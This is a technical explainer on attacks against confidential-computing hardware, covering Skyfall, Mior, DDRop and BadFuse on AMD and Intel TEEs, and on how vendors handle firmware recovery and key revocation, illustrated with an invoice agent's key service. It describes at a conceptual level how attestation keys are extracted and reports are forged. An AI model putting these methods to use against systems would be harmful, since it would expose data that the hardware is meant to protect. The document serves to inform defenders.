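These attacks suggest that AMD has been fixing individual vulnerabilities without removing the underlying problem. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that the configuration covers dozens of components with subtle dependencies, too many to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale, and calls for redesigning the interconnect. The researchers have an interest in presenting their field as important, but their view is supported by the publication of three ways to corrupt the same table in about thirteen months.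 Customers who install each fix can still reasonably expect another attack of this type.

### Skyfall: a leak behind a correct report

Skyfall, from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, became public in the same week as Mior. It also affects SEV-SNP, but it leaks data instead of falsifying a measurement. The attacker must control the hypervisor.

To find data in its cache quickly, an AMD processor uses a short hash of the address to predict where the data will be. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the prediction is sometimes wrong. The processor detects the error and discards the result, but by then it may have briefly used somebody else's data, and an attacker can infer that data from the timing of later instructions. AMD had already issued fixes for a group of such flaws, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in 2025.

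*SKYFALL* reports that the processor also calculates these hashes from physical addresses, which the earlier attacks had not exploited. An attacker who chooses an address with a matching hash can sample data that the access rules forbid it to read.

The hypervisor attacks a confidential virtual machine by deliberately making it fail to start. By that point, the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and it skips the clean-up that normally follows. The researchers used this to recover register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine, whose kernel they had changed to pause while the key was in the registers. A real victim's kernel would not pause like that, but the researchers say a hypervisor could instead interrupt the victim after single instructions until the key appears.

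An attestation report from a Skyfall victim is correct. The approved software is running on a genuine AMD processor, and nobody has altered the measurement. One part of the composite claim is still false, because an attacker outside the TEE can read the data. If the leaked data includes a disk key, the attacker can also decrypt any copy of that disk, whatever later reports show. AMD lists new microcode for Skyfall, also dated 12 August, and planned to send server makers the platform firmware in November.

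### What firmware can repair

Mior and DDRop can end in the same way, with a genuine signature under a false measurement, but their causes are different:

| | DDRop | Mior |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the host | hypervisor and BIOS | hypervisor and BIOS |
| Device | interposer on the memory bus | graphics card or similar device |
| What the attacker corrupts | TDX page tables | SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table |
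| Underlying weakness | memory encryption without freshness | routes that untrusted software can change |
| Repair | new hardware | firmware |

AMD can repair Mior without strengthening memory encryption, because the routing settings can be locked and the security processor runs firmware that AMD can change. Once the routes are correct and locked, the writes reach main memory and the table protects itself as intended.

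Firmware could at most protect selected data against DDRop. For example, the TDX module might read each new page table back from the memory module before using it, which would reveal that the empty entries had never arrived. The read would have to bypass the caches, because they would return the new data even if the memory module still held the old. The TDX module would also have to repeat the check for every later change that matters. Even then, the virtual machine's own data would remain exposed, because the processor moves it from the caches to memory whenever it needs cache space, and no software supervises each of those writes. Only hardware that checks freshness on every read would detect all dropped writes.

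Once servers have the fixes for Mior, a verifier can reject machines with older firmware, provided that the attestation reports distinguish fixed versions from unfixed ones. No such check exists for DDRop, so, as with Battering RAM, the relying party would have to know who has had access to the server.

Raising the minimum version protects against Mior only if the version numbers in a report are reliable. Because the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) depends on the firmware's patch level, a machine with old firmware should not be able to sign as an updated one. But an attacker who learned the chip's secret could compute the key for any version.

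## BadFuse: forged firmware versions on AMD's Milan processors

In May 2026, Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed how to extract this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their paper, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, combines two software-only attacks. MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's code on the security processor, and BadFuse uses that access to recover the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. After that, a verifier can't tell a patched Milan machine from an unpatched one.

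### How AMD ties the signing key to the firmware version

Before SEV-SNP, each AMD chip signed its attestation reports with one fixed key, the Chip Endorsement Key. The report listed the firmware version, but the key did not depend on it. An attacker could load old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign reports that falsely listed the latest version. Updating the firmware did not help, because the stolen key stayed valid. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) adds that AMD had no way to revoke it.

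AMD addresses this problem with the VCEK. Each chip contains a root seed, a secret 256-bit number stored in fuses, which are switches that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. When the machine starts, the boot ROM, a program built permanently into the chip, hashes the seed repeatedly and gives the firmware only the result that matches the firmware's version. The older the version, the more times the boot ROM has hashed the seed.

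A chain of four versions shows the principle. Suppose the root seed is 17, and the hash function squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by 77:

| Firmware version | Link | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | root seed |
| 3 | 58 | 17² = 289 = 3 × 77 + 58 |
| 2 | 53 | 58² = 3364 = 43 × 77 + 53 |
| 1 | 37 | 53² = 2809 = 36 × 77 + 37 |

A machine with version 2 receives 53. It can square 53 and divide by 77 to get a remainder of 37, the link for version 1. To pass as version 3, it would have to find the number whose square leaves a remainder of 53. Four numbers below 77 fit (19, 30, 47 and 58), and nothing about 53 reveals which is right. An attacker could try all four here, but a real chip applies a cryptographic hash function to 256-bit values, which nobody can reverse in practice.

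Suppose AMD finds a flaw in version 2 and releases version 3. An attacker keeps version 2 on the machine, exploits the flaw and steals every secret the firmware holds. The attacker can write "version 3" in a report, but can only sign it with a key derived from 53 or 37. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificate for this chip at version 3. The key in that certificate derives from 58, so the signature doesn't match and the verifier rejects the report.

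Milan allows version numbers from 0 to 255. The root seed is the link for version 255, so hashing the seed 255 − v times gives the link for version v. Milan uses three such chains in a row, for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, and each after the first starts from a result of the one before.

AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute older keys. Its *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) explains that this allows secrets to move from an earlier version to the current one. For example, a virtual machine can still obtain the key it used to encrypt its data before an update. A cloud provider can also install new firmware and keep signing with the old key until customers have fetched the new certificates.

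### MilanLaunchy: running code under old firmware

The security processor should run only firmware that AMD has signed. On Milan, AMD can also encrypt the firmware, and the signature then covers the encrypted file but not the decrypted program. The decryption key is in a separate file, which the boot ROM authenticates with a secret that is the same in every Milan processor. Anyone who extracts this secret from one processor can therefore replace the decryption key on all of them. The firmware's signature is still valid after the key is replaced, but the firmware decrypts to a different program.

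Decrypting with a wrong key normally produces gibberish, but an attacker can keep trying keys until the first instruction happens to be a useful one. Instructions on this processor are 32 bits long, so the search takes about 2³² attempts, which Shen and Qin completed in a few minutes on average. One instruction is enough because it can jump to code the attacker has already placed in the security processor's memory. Controlling the second instruction as well would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is infeasible.

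The flaw was several years old. Shawn Hoffman of Microsoft had reported it, and AMD (2021) included it in a November bulletin on server vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2021-26315 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes it to insufficient checks on the decrypted firmware. Neither notice explained how to exploit the flaw, so Shen and Qin had to work that out from the firmware.

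AMD could not correct the boot ROM, which is part of the silicon, so it stopped issuing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's version number. Milan does not prevent downgrades, so an operator can still load the old firmware and carry out the attack. But the boot ROM then releases the link for the lowest version. In the example above, the attacker would be stuck with version 37. The hash chain therefore limited the damage from a flaw that AMD could not remove, as AMD had designed it to do.

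### BadFuse: from writable fuses to the root seed

The boot ROM reads the root seed from fuses when the machine starts, then blocks further reads until the next power cycle. Firmware that tries to read the fuses afterwards gets only zeros. But AMD's firmware also contains a function for burning fuses, which server manufacturers use to lock a processor to their own BIOS. Shen and Qin found that the same function can burn the fuses that hold the root seed and other security settings. Either the hardware has no write protection for these fuses or AMD leaves it off by default.

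The researchers used this to recover the seed in two independent ways. One exploits an undocumented group of fuses that can hold the fingerprint of a public key. These fuses are normally empty, in which case the boot ROM accepts firmware signed with AMD's key. If an attacker burns in the fingerprint of their own key, the boot ROM accepts firmware signed with that key instead. The attacker can then sign malicious firmware and give it version number 255. The boot ROM doesn't hash the root seed for version 255, so the value it provides to the firmware is as useful as the seed.

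The other way recovers the seed bit by bit. The attacker burns one fuse, restarts the machine and looks at the attestation key. If the key has changed, the bit was 0 before. If the key is the same, the bit was already 1, and burning it again had no effect. With a four-bit seed of 0110, the attack would go like this:

| Fuse burned | Seed afterwards | Does the key change? | Original bit |
|---|---|---|---|
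| first | 1110 | yes | 0 |
| second | 1110 | no | 1 |
| third | 1110 | no | 1 |
| fourth | 1111 | yes | 0 |

The last column shows the original seed. Recovering a real seed takes 256 restarts, or about 21 hours at five minutes each. Milan has error correction and a checksum that could detect the altered bits, but AMD does not enable them for the seed.

This method damages the chip by setting every bit of its seed to 1. AMD's certificates still refer to the original seed, so genuine reports from that chip should no longer pass verification. The attacker has a copy of the original seed and can use it to sign reports on any computer. The method with the substituted public key leaves the seed intact.

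Shen and Qin ran their experiments on EPYC 7413 processors in a Tyan server board, with Ubuntu 22.04 and Linux kernel 6.12. They installed the manipulated firmware through the board's remote management controller, so the attack did not require opening the server. They tested only this Milan model, but they have published the code for the whole attack, so others can check the result.

An older experiment supports the BadFuse finding that attackers can obtain the root seed. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues made the boot ROM of AMD's security processor accept a false key by briefly lowering the processor's voltage at the right moment. The equipment cost about $42. They extracted the seeds and computed valid VCEKs for arbitrary firmware versions on Milan. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with extracted keys, so that anyone could check the signatures against public keys from AMD's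 servers. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement. Someone with physical access to a Milan server could therefore forge firmware versions five years before BadFuse, which extended the attack to people without physical access.

### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 24 February, then asked for an extension to 12 May because the flaw also affects some of its Threadripper PRO workstation processors. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April, AMD replied that its internal expert did not believe any action was necessary, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

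AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. According to the notice, the attack is not possible on Milan firmware from release 1.0.0.3 onwards. The notice does not mention BadFuse, the root seed or forged firmware versions. A customer who reads only this notice would conclude that a Milan machine with up-to-date firmware is safe, and that a machine's attestation report will show if its firmware is outdated.

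AMD's reasoning is unconvincing because the 2021 fix left the flaw in every Milan chip and relied on the hash chain to stop old firmware from passing as new. BadFuse defeats the hash chain, so the fix does not protect against it. The attack is impossible on a machine that runs recent firmware, but the host's operator chooses the firmware, and under SEV-SNP's threat model, that operator may be malicious.

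For the Threadripper PRO processors, AMD recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the flash memory the machine boots from. The same controls would help an honest cloud provider protect its Milan servers from intruders. But they give a relying party no assurance about the provider itself, or about a Milan server that an attacker owns.

### Possible repairs and later processors

Shen and Qin propose several hardware changes. AMD could remove the option of substituting a public key, or mix the public key into the derivation so that firmware signed under a different key gets different links. AMD could also block writes to the seed's fuses, or enforce the error correction and checksum so that the bit-by-bit method fails.

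A more thorough change would derive the attestation key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. Malicious firmware labeled version 255 would then still get the wrong key. But newer firmware could no longer compute older keys, and AMD could no longer publish several releases under one version number.

These proposals cannot fix the Milan chips already in use. Changing how the boot ROM derives keys requires new chips. Even if AMD found a way to lock the fuses on existing chips, attackers would not apply it to their own machines, and it would not invalidate a seed that somebody had already extracted.

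MilanLaunchy does not work on the later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, because they also compare the decrypted firmware with a hash signed by AMD. But BadFuse can start from any flaw that lets an attacker run code on the security processor, and newer chips have had such flaws. The physical attack for which AMD issued fixes in late 2025 also affects the Zen 4 EPYC 8004 and 9004 series. In a May 2026 bulletin on its EPYC processors, AMD (2026) describes another flaw that might let a local administrator run code on the security processor.

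It is not known whether such an attacker could also write to the root seed's fuses on these chips. Shen and Qin mapped the fuses only on Milan. Nobody has shown that BadFuse works on later generations, but AMD has not published anything about the fuses that would rule it out.

### Which Milan reports a verifier can still believe

A valid signature from a Milan chip now shows only that the signer knew the chip's root seed or a value derived from it, so it no longer proves that AMD's firmware on that chip wrote the report. A forger with the seed can choose everything in the report, including the measurement, the bit that AMD added against BadRAM, and the firmware versions, even ones that AMD has not released yet.

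Whether it helps to reject old versions depends on what the attacker has:

| The attacker has | Versions the attacker can sign for | Does a minimum version help? |
|---|---|---|
| control of the security processor under old firmware | the old version and earlier ones | yes |
| the chip's root seed | all versions | no |

A verifier should keep its minimum firmware version, because the requirement still excludes attackers who have not extracted a seed and makes honest operators install fixes for other flaws. But meeting the minimum does not prove that a Milan machine is patched, so a relying party that accepts Milan chips from unknown operators cannot depend on AMD's fixes for BadRAM and Mior to protect it.

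Guarding the server helps less here than against an interposer, because a remote administrator, or an intruder with the same access, can extract the seed without entering the building. Reinstalling the BIOS, the hypervisor and every virtual machine does not repair the damage, because the provider cannot give the chip a new seed. To believe a report from a Milan chip, a verifier would have to know which chip it is and trust everyone who has had administrative control over it since it left the factory.

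If the invoice agent's key service accepts any Milan processor with recent firmware, an attacker can buy a used Milan server, extract its seed and use a forged report to obtain the tool server's payment credentials, as they could with a Provisioning Certification Key stolen from an Intel machine.

The company can prevent this by refusing all Milan processors. AMD uses a separate root key for Milan, so a seed from a Milan chip cannot produce a report whose certificates lead to a later generation's root key. The key service has to identify the generation from the certificates, because a forger can write any processor model in the report itself.

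### What it would take to revoke one chip

An ordinary revocation list cannot exclude only the chips whose seeds have leaked, as a company that depends on Milan servers might prefer. Such a list identifies each certificate by its serial number, and according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. An entry for one chip would therefore match all the others of its generation. Revoking a single key would also achieve little, because the thief can compute the keys for all other firmware versions.

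A usable ban would have to specify the chip's hardware identifier. AMD includes this identifier in every VCEK certificate it signs, so a forger cannot change it. AMD could refuse to issue further certificates for a banned chip, but those it has already issued are valid for seven years, and the attacker may have kept copies. Verifiers would therefore need to check every report against their own list of banned identifiers.

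They would also have to find out which chips belong on the list, and a forged report contains no sign of the theft. A list of permitted chips is safer because the verifier rejects every unlisted chip, including any whose compromise hasn't been discovered. The permitted chips still need trustworthy operators, since an operator can extract the seed from a listed chip as easily as from any other.

### Is the cloud providers' key affected?

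SEV-SNP can also sign reports with a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which belongs to a cloud provider instead of a single chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a separate seed for each combination of provider and processor generation. AMD keeps these seeds on its servers. When a provider requests a VLEK for a machine, AMD computes the link for a particular firmware version and encrypts it with a key that only that machine's chip should be able to derive. The provider then loads the encrypted link into the machine.

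BadFuse does not reveal AMD's seed for the VLEK, and AMD supplies VLEKs only to enrolled providers, so an attacker with a Milan server at home cannot obtain one. The attack with the used server therefore fails if the key service accepts only reports signed with the VLEK of a provider it trusts.

An attacker inside the provider's organisation might still succeed. Shen and Qin write that the VCEK protects the VLEK on its way to the chip, so the VLEK is as secure as the VCEK. If they are right, someone who has extracted a machine's root seed could decrypt the VLEK sent to that machine. AMD states that the transport key derives from a secret unique to the chip but does not specify which one. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate stealing a VLEK.

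Such a theft would give the attacker a link for one firmware version, which yields the keys for that version and older ones but not for newer ones. Requiring a higher minimum version would lock the attacker out, at least until the same machine received its next VLEK. The provider's other Milan machines use the same VLEK for the same firmware version, and its certificate does not identify a chip. A customer could therefore exclude the compromised machine only by rejecting VLEK reports from all the provider's Milan machines with that firmware.

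## TCB recovery and key revocation at Intel, AMD and Nvidia

A verifier may have to stop trusting a machine because its firmware has a known flaw, or because somebody has stolen its key. Vendors deal with flawed firmware through trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. The TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be sound for a guarantee to hold. The vendor issues a fix and lets verifiers tell fixed machines from unfixed ones. If a key is stolen, the vendor instead revokes that machine's certificate. The Intel machine in the TEE.fail experiment had the best possible firmware status, so checking its version numbers could not have exposed the forged reports.

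### An Intel recovery from flaw to verdict

In August 2025, Intel disclosed a flaw in its Xeon 6 server processors that it lists as "memory overlap". An attacker with high privileges on the machine could use it to gain more, and Intel rated it 7.9 out of 10. The fix was part of the recovery that Intel numbers 20. Such a recovery has five steps:

1. Intel releases new microcode, and server makers build it into their BIOS updates.
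2. Intel publishes new version data for each affected processor model, with a signature that leads back to its root certificate. The data lists combinations of version numbers and gives each combination a status.
3. The operator installs the fixes. The Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) depends on the microcode's security version, so the machine now has a new PCK.
4. The operator obtains a certificate for the new PCK, which contains the machine's new version numbers.
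5. A verifier compares the certificate with the new data. A fixed machine receives the status UpToDate. An unfixed one, which was UpToDate under the old data, becomes OutOfDate.

The general name for signed vendor data of this kind, including revocation lists, is collateral.

One recovery can require several updates. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, the microcode update for the memory-overlap flaw can take effect while a Xeon 6 server is running. But two other entries in recovery 20 require a new BIOS on the same processors, and another requires a new TDX module. The server's status becomes UpToDate only when all these updates are installed.

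Intel documents a fixed procedure for the comparison in step 5. A PCK certificate contains sixteen version numbers for parts of the platform and one for the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), the Intel program that uses the PCK. The verifier starts with the newest combination in Intel's data and checks whether all the machine's numbers are at least as high. If any number is lower, the verifier moves to the next combination. The first combination whose numbers the machine meets or exceeds determines the status.

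An honest operator can install a fix and still get an OutOfDate verdict, because the verdict doesn't change until the machine also has a certificate that reflects the fix. In the forum thread *TCB_OUT_OF_DATE despite TCB recovery*, CLauverjat had updated the microcode and the SGX software on a Dell server, but the verifier still returned OutOfDate. The PCK certificate gave the PCE's version as 11, and Intel's data required 13.

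### What the statuses mean

Intel's data uses five basic statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has every fix that the data requires. |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but the protected program may need its own defence against a known flaw. |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but a hardware setting may leave the machine exposed. |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks a required fix. |
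| Revoked | Intel no longer considers machines at this version level trustworthy. |

Two more statuses combine ConfigurationNeeded with SWHardeningNeeded or OutOfDate.

A fully patched machine can still fail a policy that accepts only UpToDate. For several flaws, Intel gives a machine the status ConfigurationNeeded if hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core, is on. For SWHardeningNeeded, Intel's data cannot show whether a particular enclave contains the necessary defences. The customer has to check the source code for them, then rely on the measurement to identify the program.

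The Revoked status applies to a version level, and so to every machine of that model at that level. It is easy to confuse with key revocation, but when Intel revokes one machine's certificate, the version data does not change.

Old processors also lose their good status after Intel stops servicing the model entirely. The next TCB recovery adds a notice to the model's version data, and Intel states that a machine with this notice cannot receive a positive result. Until that recovery, the verifier has no new data, even though Intel has stopped looking for flaws in the processor.

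### Early and standard data

Intel keeps more than one valid set of version data at a time. The "early" set reflects a TCB recovery from the day of public disclosure, while the "standard" set, which verifiers receive by default, reflects it 12 months later.

Further recoveries can occur within those 12 months. Intel therefore gives each set an evaluation number, which increases with every recovery. A verifier can use this number to request the current standard set, the current early set or any set between them. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel describes a customer who wants the data for one recovery after a second has followed it. The early set would be too new and the standard set too old, so the customer requests the number in between. If a verifier requests a set older than the standard one, Intel's service replies that the data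 is gone.

Suppose the invoice agent's planner runs on a fourth-generation Xeon server with version 1.5.16 of the TDX module, and everything else on the server is current. On Intel's schedule, recovery 20 entered the standard set on 12 August 2026, and recovery 21 will enter it on 10 February 2027. On 1 September 2026, two verifiers could examine the same attestation report and disagree:

| Data that the verifier requests | TDX module version required | Verdict |
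|---|---|---|
| no set specified, so standard (recovery 20) | 1.5.16 | UpToDate |
| evaluation number 21 | 1.5.24 | OutOfDate |

Both verifiers apply Intel's procedure correctly and use data with a valid Intel signature. The missing update fixes flaws that Intel had disclosed in February, which allow reads and writes outside the intended memory. If the key service uses the default data, it releases the planner's keys to this machine.

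By September, the planner's server had further known flaws. On 11 August 2026, the day before recovery 20 became standard, Intel (2026) disclosed three flaws in the TDX module. On fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, they affect versions 1.5.28 and earlier. The worst could let a privileged attacker read and change data, though the attack is complex. The default data had just started to require a version that lacked the fixes for both sets of flaws.

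Intel lengthened the delay in stages. An older Intel guide puts it at about six to eight weeks. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that outdated data stayed valid for up to six months after the March 2024 recovery and for 12 months after the November 2024 one. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation products and raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

Beekman's main objection was that verifiers could not tell the sets apart. A customer often receives collateral from the cloud provider's local copy, so the provider supplies the data used to judge its own machines. A provider could postpone an update for a year and supply the older data, which would still carry a valid Intel signature. In spring 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of the evaluation numbers and their dates. A verifier can now check that the data is recent enough, but only if its operator adds that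 check. Automata, whose blockchain verifier accepted a forged report from the TEE.fail researchers, now offers a component that stores these numbers and supports both early and standard policies.

### Grace periods

Intel waits after a disclosure before marking unpatched machines OutOfDate, so that customers don't lose service on machines their providers have not yet patched. However, Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, applies the newest data at once, and Intel notes that statuses other than UpToDate are fairly common after a recovery. Customers who want to keep working then need a grace period during which they accept an outdated machine.

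The simplest way to create a grace period is to keep using the previous version of the data. Each file has an expiry date, typically 30 days after issue, which limits the grace period unless Intel extends it. Everyone who uses the same local copy gets the same grace period.

A customer can also tell the verifier to accept expired collateral, which allows a longer grace period. Accepting expired revocation lists is risky, because the verifier would miss newly stolen keys. The version data and the revocation lists are separate files, so a customer can postpone updating the version data and still refresh the revocation lists.

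A third method uses the date that Intel attaches to each version level. One of Intel's sample policies accepts an outdated machine until seven months after this date. Because the seven months start from the date of the machine's old level rather than from the new flaw, the actual grace period is shorter. Suppose the planner's level is dated 12 August 2025, and recovery 21 makes it outdated on 10 February 2026. The grace period ends on 12 March, 30 days later. If the recoveries had been eight months apart, there would have been no grace period.

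Early data can also be wrong. In May 2025, Intel published data for recovery 19 that required a BIOS update on some machines that should have needed only a microcode update at runtime. Scott_R_Intel announced in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that the data would be corrected on 8 August, nearly three months after it was published. Until then, operators who had installed an adequate fix could not get the best status from the early data. After the correction, they still needed new PCK certificates and had to refresh their stored collateral.

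Intel's verification library could also omit advisories about the TDX module from the list of security advisories that accompanies a status, although the status itself was correct. Intel fixed this in a release at the end of 2025. Before that, a customer whose policy accepted outdated machines unless a particular advisory appeared could have admitted a machine the policy was meant to exclude.

For the invoice agent, a reasonable policy would be for the company to request the early data, assess the flaws behind each recovery, and then grant a short grace period for each flaw. With the default data, it would be exposed to every disclosed flaw for a year without having decided to accept that risk.

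### What has changed since SGX.Fail

SGX.Fail had already examined in 2022 whether Intel's recoveries protected products in actual use, and found that machines with publicly known flaws kept a trusted status for months. It studied Secret Network and PowerDVD, a program that plays copy-protected Blu-ray discs and depended on SGX to protect their content. Neither product met its original security goals. The paper attributed this to Intel's long update timelines and the manual work that each update required.

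Secret Network's delay left such a gap. For about two months after Intel disclosed the flaws of August 2022, someone with a vulnerable machine could still join the network, receive its seed and use a published attack to extract it.

At the time, many products relied on an older attestation system in which Intel checked the reports. Some customers wanted a longer grace period and others wanted none, but Intel had to set a single policy for all of them. In the newer system, customers run their own verifiers and can set their own policies. Intel also introduced the early data, and when it disclosed Downfall, another flaw that could expose SGX keys, in August 2023, customers could get the new version data the same day.

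The delay after disclosure has therefore fallen from months to nothing for customers who request the early data, but has grown to a year for those who use the default. Both groups also face the period before disclosure, when only Intel and the discoverers are supposed to know about the flaw. For Downfall, this period lasted nearly 12 months. If a flaw discovered today took as long to disclose, a verifier using the default data might keep accepting vulnerable machines for almost two years after the discovery.

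### Revoking one machine's PCK

Two Intel certificate authorities issue PCK certificates, and each publishes a certificate revocation list, a signed list of certificates it has withdrawn. A verifier should reject any report that depends on a listed certificate, whatever the status of the machine's firmware. Only Intel can add an entry, so a machine's owner or a deceived customer can at most ask Intel to add one.

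According to Intel, verifiers needed a copy of the revocation list dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public, to reject reports from the TEE.fail researchers' bot. The sample verification tool that came with the bot contained a copy of the old list, so it continued to accept the bot's reports.

A revocation therefore takes effect at different times for different verifiers. A verifier that downloads the list every day might accept a stolen key for one more day, and one that relies on a monthly copy might accept it for one more month. Some verifiers may stop receiving updates without anyone noticing. According to Scott_R_Intel's *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Intel planned to switch off two older versions of its collateral service, both of which supplied revocation lists, on 13 May 2026. If an operator did not switch to the current version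 and allowed expired collateral, the verifier would keep working with the last list it had downloaded.

The bot was an easy case for Intel because the researchers had published its reports, which identified the machine. In its notice, Intel invites anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to contact its security team, but does not specify what evidence it needs or how quickly it will act. A victim may have little evidence, since a careful forgery looks exactly like a genuine report. The best evidence would be the private key itself or a validly signed report that no real machine could produce, such as one with an impossible measurement, but criminals would have no reason to supply either.

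Intel has responded more cautiously to a claim about a key shared by many chips. In March 2026, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced that they had extracted such a key from a Gemini Lake processor, a low-power model for inexpensive computers. The key decrypts each chip's individual SGX key. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had used old flaws on a machine without the latest fixes or the recommended settings, and that TDX was not affected. Intel then added a security advisory reference to the version data for the first affected model and described the change as "informational". A relying party that wanted to exclude these chips would have to act on the advisory itself.

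### Does a later recovery retire a stolen PCK?

A recovery can make a stolen PCK less useful even if Intel never learns of the theft. The certificate for that PCK permanently contains the version numbers from the time of the theft. When a later recovery requires newer microcode, verifiers with the new data will classify every report from the stolen key as OutOfDate. With the standard data, this takes at least a year. An attacker who still has the machine can update it and extract the next PCK the same way, because the new microcode does not stop an interposer from recording memory traffic.

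Some recoveries do not affect a stolen PCK. Recovery 21, for example, requires only a new TDX module, and under Intel's procedure the verifier reads the module's version from the TDX report, not the PCK certificate. A genuine machine reports its true version, but someone with a stolen PCK can forge a report with whatever version the new data requires. The recovery would therefore exclude the planner's genuine but outdated server and still admit the forger.

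### What SGX Factory Reset changes

Whether a server's owner can replace a PCK that may have leaked depends on where the key comes from. On a machine with a single processor package, the PCK derives from a secret in the chip's fuses, and Intel keeps a copy of that secret, as Johnson and colleagues explain. The owner cannot change the secret. On a server designed for several processors, the PCK derives from random platform keys that the processors agree on when someone first assembles the machine.

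The BIOS of such a server has an SGX Factory Reset setting that deletes the stored platform keys. The processors generate new ones at the next start. Intel treats the result as a new platform, which the owner has to register before it can obtain PCK certificates. During registration, Intel checks that each processor is genuine and that the processor's own certificate, which is separate from the PCK certificate, is still valid.

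CLauverjat used this setting to repair the server with the outdated certificate. After the reset, the server's status changed from OutOfDate to SWHardeningNeeded. The reset also destroyed the keys that enclaves on the server had used to encrypt their stored data. This did no harm because the server held nothing important, but an agent would lose any records that its sub-agent kept only in such storage.

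A reset does not revoke the old PCK. Suppose an attacker copied the PCK of the sub-agent's server before the company bought it. When the company resets the server and registers it again, the server's new reports are protected because they depend on a new key. But the attacker still has the old key and its certificate, and can continue to forge reports with them. A relying party that accepts any Intel machine will accept those forgeries until Intel puts the old certificate on the revocation list.

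A dishonest owner can also use the reset to get around revocation. If Intel revokes only the PCK certificate, the owner can reset the server, register it as a new platform and extract the new key. Intel can prevent this by revoking the processors themselves, because its registration service refuses revoked processors. Intel's notice about the TEE.fail bot mentions only the lists of PCK certificates, so it is not clear whether Intel also blocked the researchers' processors.

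In the November 2025 forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a customer named Elod asked Intel which recovery methods it supports, how long they take and when verifiers would reject the compromised key. Elod was concerned about second-hand processors, whose keys someone might have stolen months or years before, and also asked whether it would be enough to inspect the server physically and then lock it up. At the end of that month, the forum showed no reply.

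Intel's technical documents suggest that if the owner inspects a multi-processor server, removes any interposer, resets the platform keys and then keeps the server locked, an attacker who knows only the old PCK should not be able to calculate the new one. This assumes that the attacker has not obtained the secrets inside the processors and that the owner is honest. Neither the new certificate nor the attestation report contains evidence of the inspection.

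### AMD leaves the minimum version to the customer

AMD's security bulletins list the firmware versions that contain a fix, and customers set the minimum versions in their own verifiers. AMD does not assign statuses such as OutOfDate. A customer can reject vulnerable firmware on the day of disclosure, without waiting for a second data set. But a customer who misses the bulletin may accept the old version indefinitely, because AMD has no default that would eventually reject it.

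Customers can also act only as quickly as fixes become available. For Mior, the platform firmware was due about four months after the SEV firmware, so a customer who required the complete fix in August would probably have had no machines to use.

A SEV-SNP report contains several sets of version numbers, including one for the firmware currently running and one for the firmware that was running when the virtual machine started. Another, the "reported" version, determines which Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) signs the report. If a provider keeps signing with the old key after an update, a patched machine's firmware looks older than it is. A verifier that relies on the reported version may then reject the machine unnecessarily, but this is safer than accepting an unpatched one.

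AMD cannot fully exclude a single chip through its certificate service and revocation lists, because stored VCEK certificates remain valid for years and all have the same serial number. But AMD can use the revocation list for a processor generation to revoke the SEV signing key, which certifies every chip of that generation. In principle, it could then create a new key and issue new certificates to all chips except the compromised ones. Revoking the old key would also invalidate the attacker's stored certificates. But every uncompromised machine of that generation would fail attestation until its operator fetched a new certificate, and AMD would first have to know which chips to leave out.

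### Nvidia's reference values and certificate checks

Nvidia can withdraw approval from a version or from a single GPU. The following table compares its channels with AMD's:

| Channel | What the vendor can withdraw | When a verifier notices |
|---|---|---|
| AMD: minimum versions | nothing directly, because the customer sets the limit | when the customer changes the policy |
| AMD: certificate service | future certificates for one chip | when it needs a certificate it has not stored |
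| AMD: revocation list | the signing key of a whole generation | when it fetches a new list |
| Nvidia: reference values | approval of a firmware or driver version | when it fetches the values again |
| Nvidia: certificate status | the certificate of one GPU, or one above it in the chain | at the next status check |
| Nvidia: attestation service | a positive verdict | at the next request |

Nvidia signs a separate file of reference values for each version of the GPU's firmware and driver. If it finds a flaw in one version, it can stop supplying that file or revoke the certificate used to sign it. A verifier that has stored the file and does not check whether the certificate has been revoked will continue to accept the version. As with AMD, a customer can also refuse a version without waiting for Nvidia.

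Nvidia handles revocation for individual GPUs through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier requests the status of a particular certificate and receives a signed response, instead of downloading a list of revoked certificates. A revocation can therefore take effect at the next attestation, unless the verifier uses a stored response that has not yet expired. Nvidia can also revoke a certificate temporarily by putting it on hold, but customers can set Nvidia's verification software to accept certificates that are on hold.

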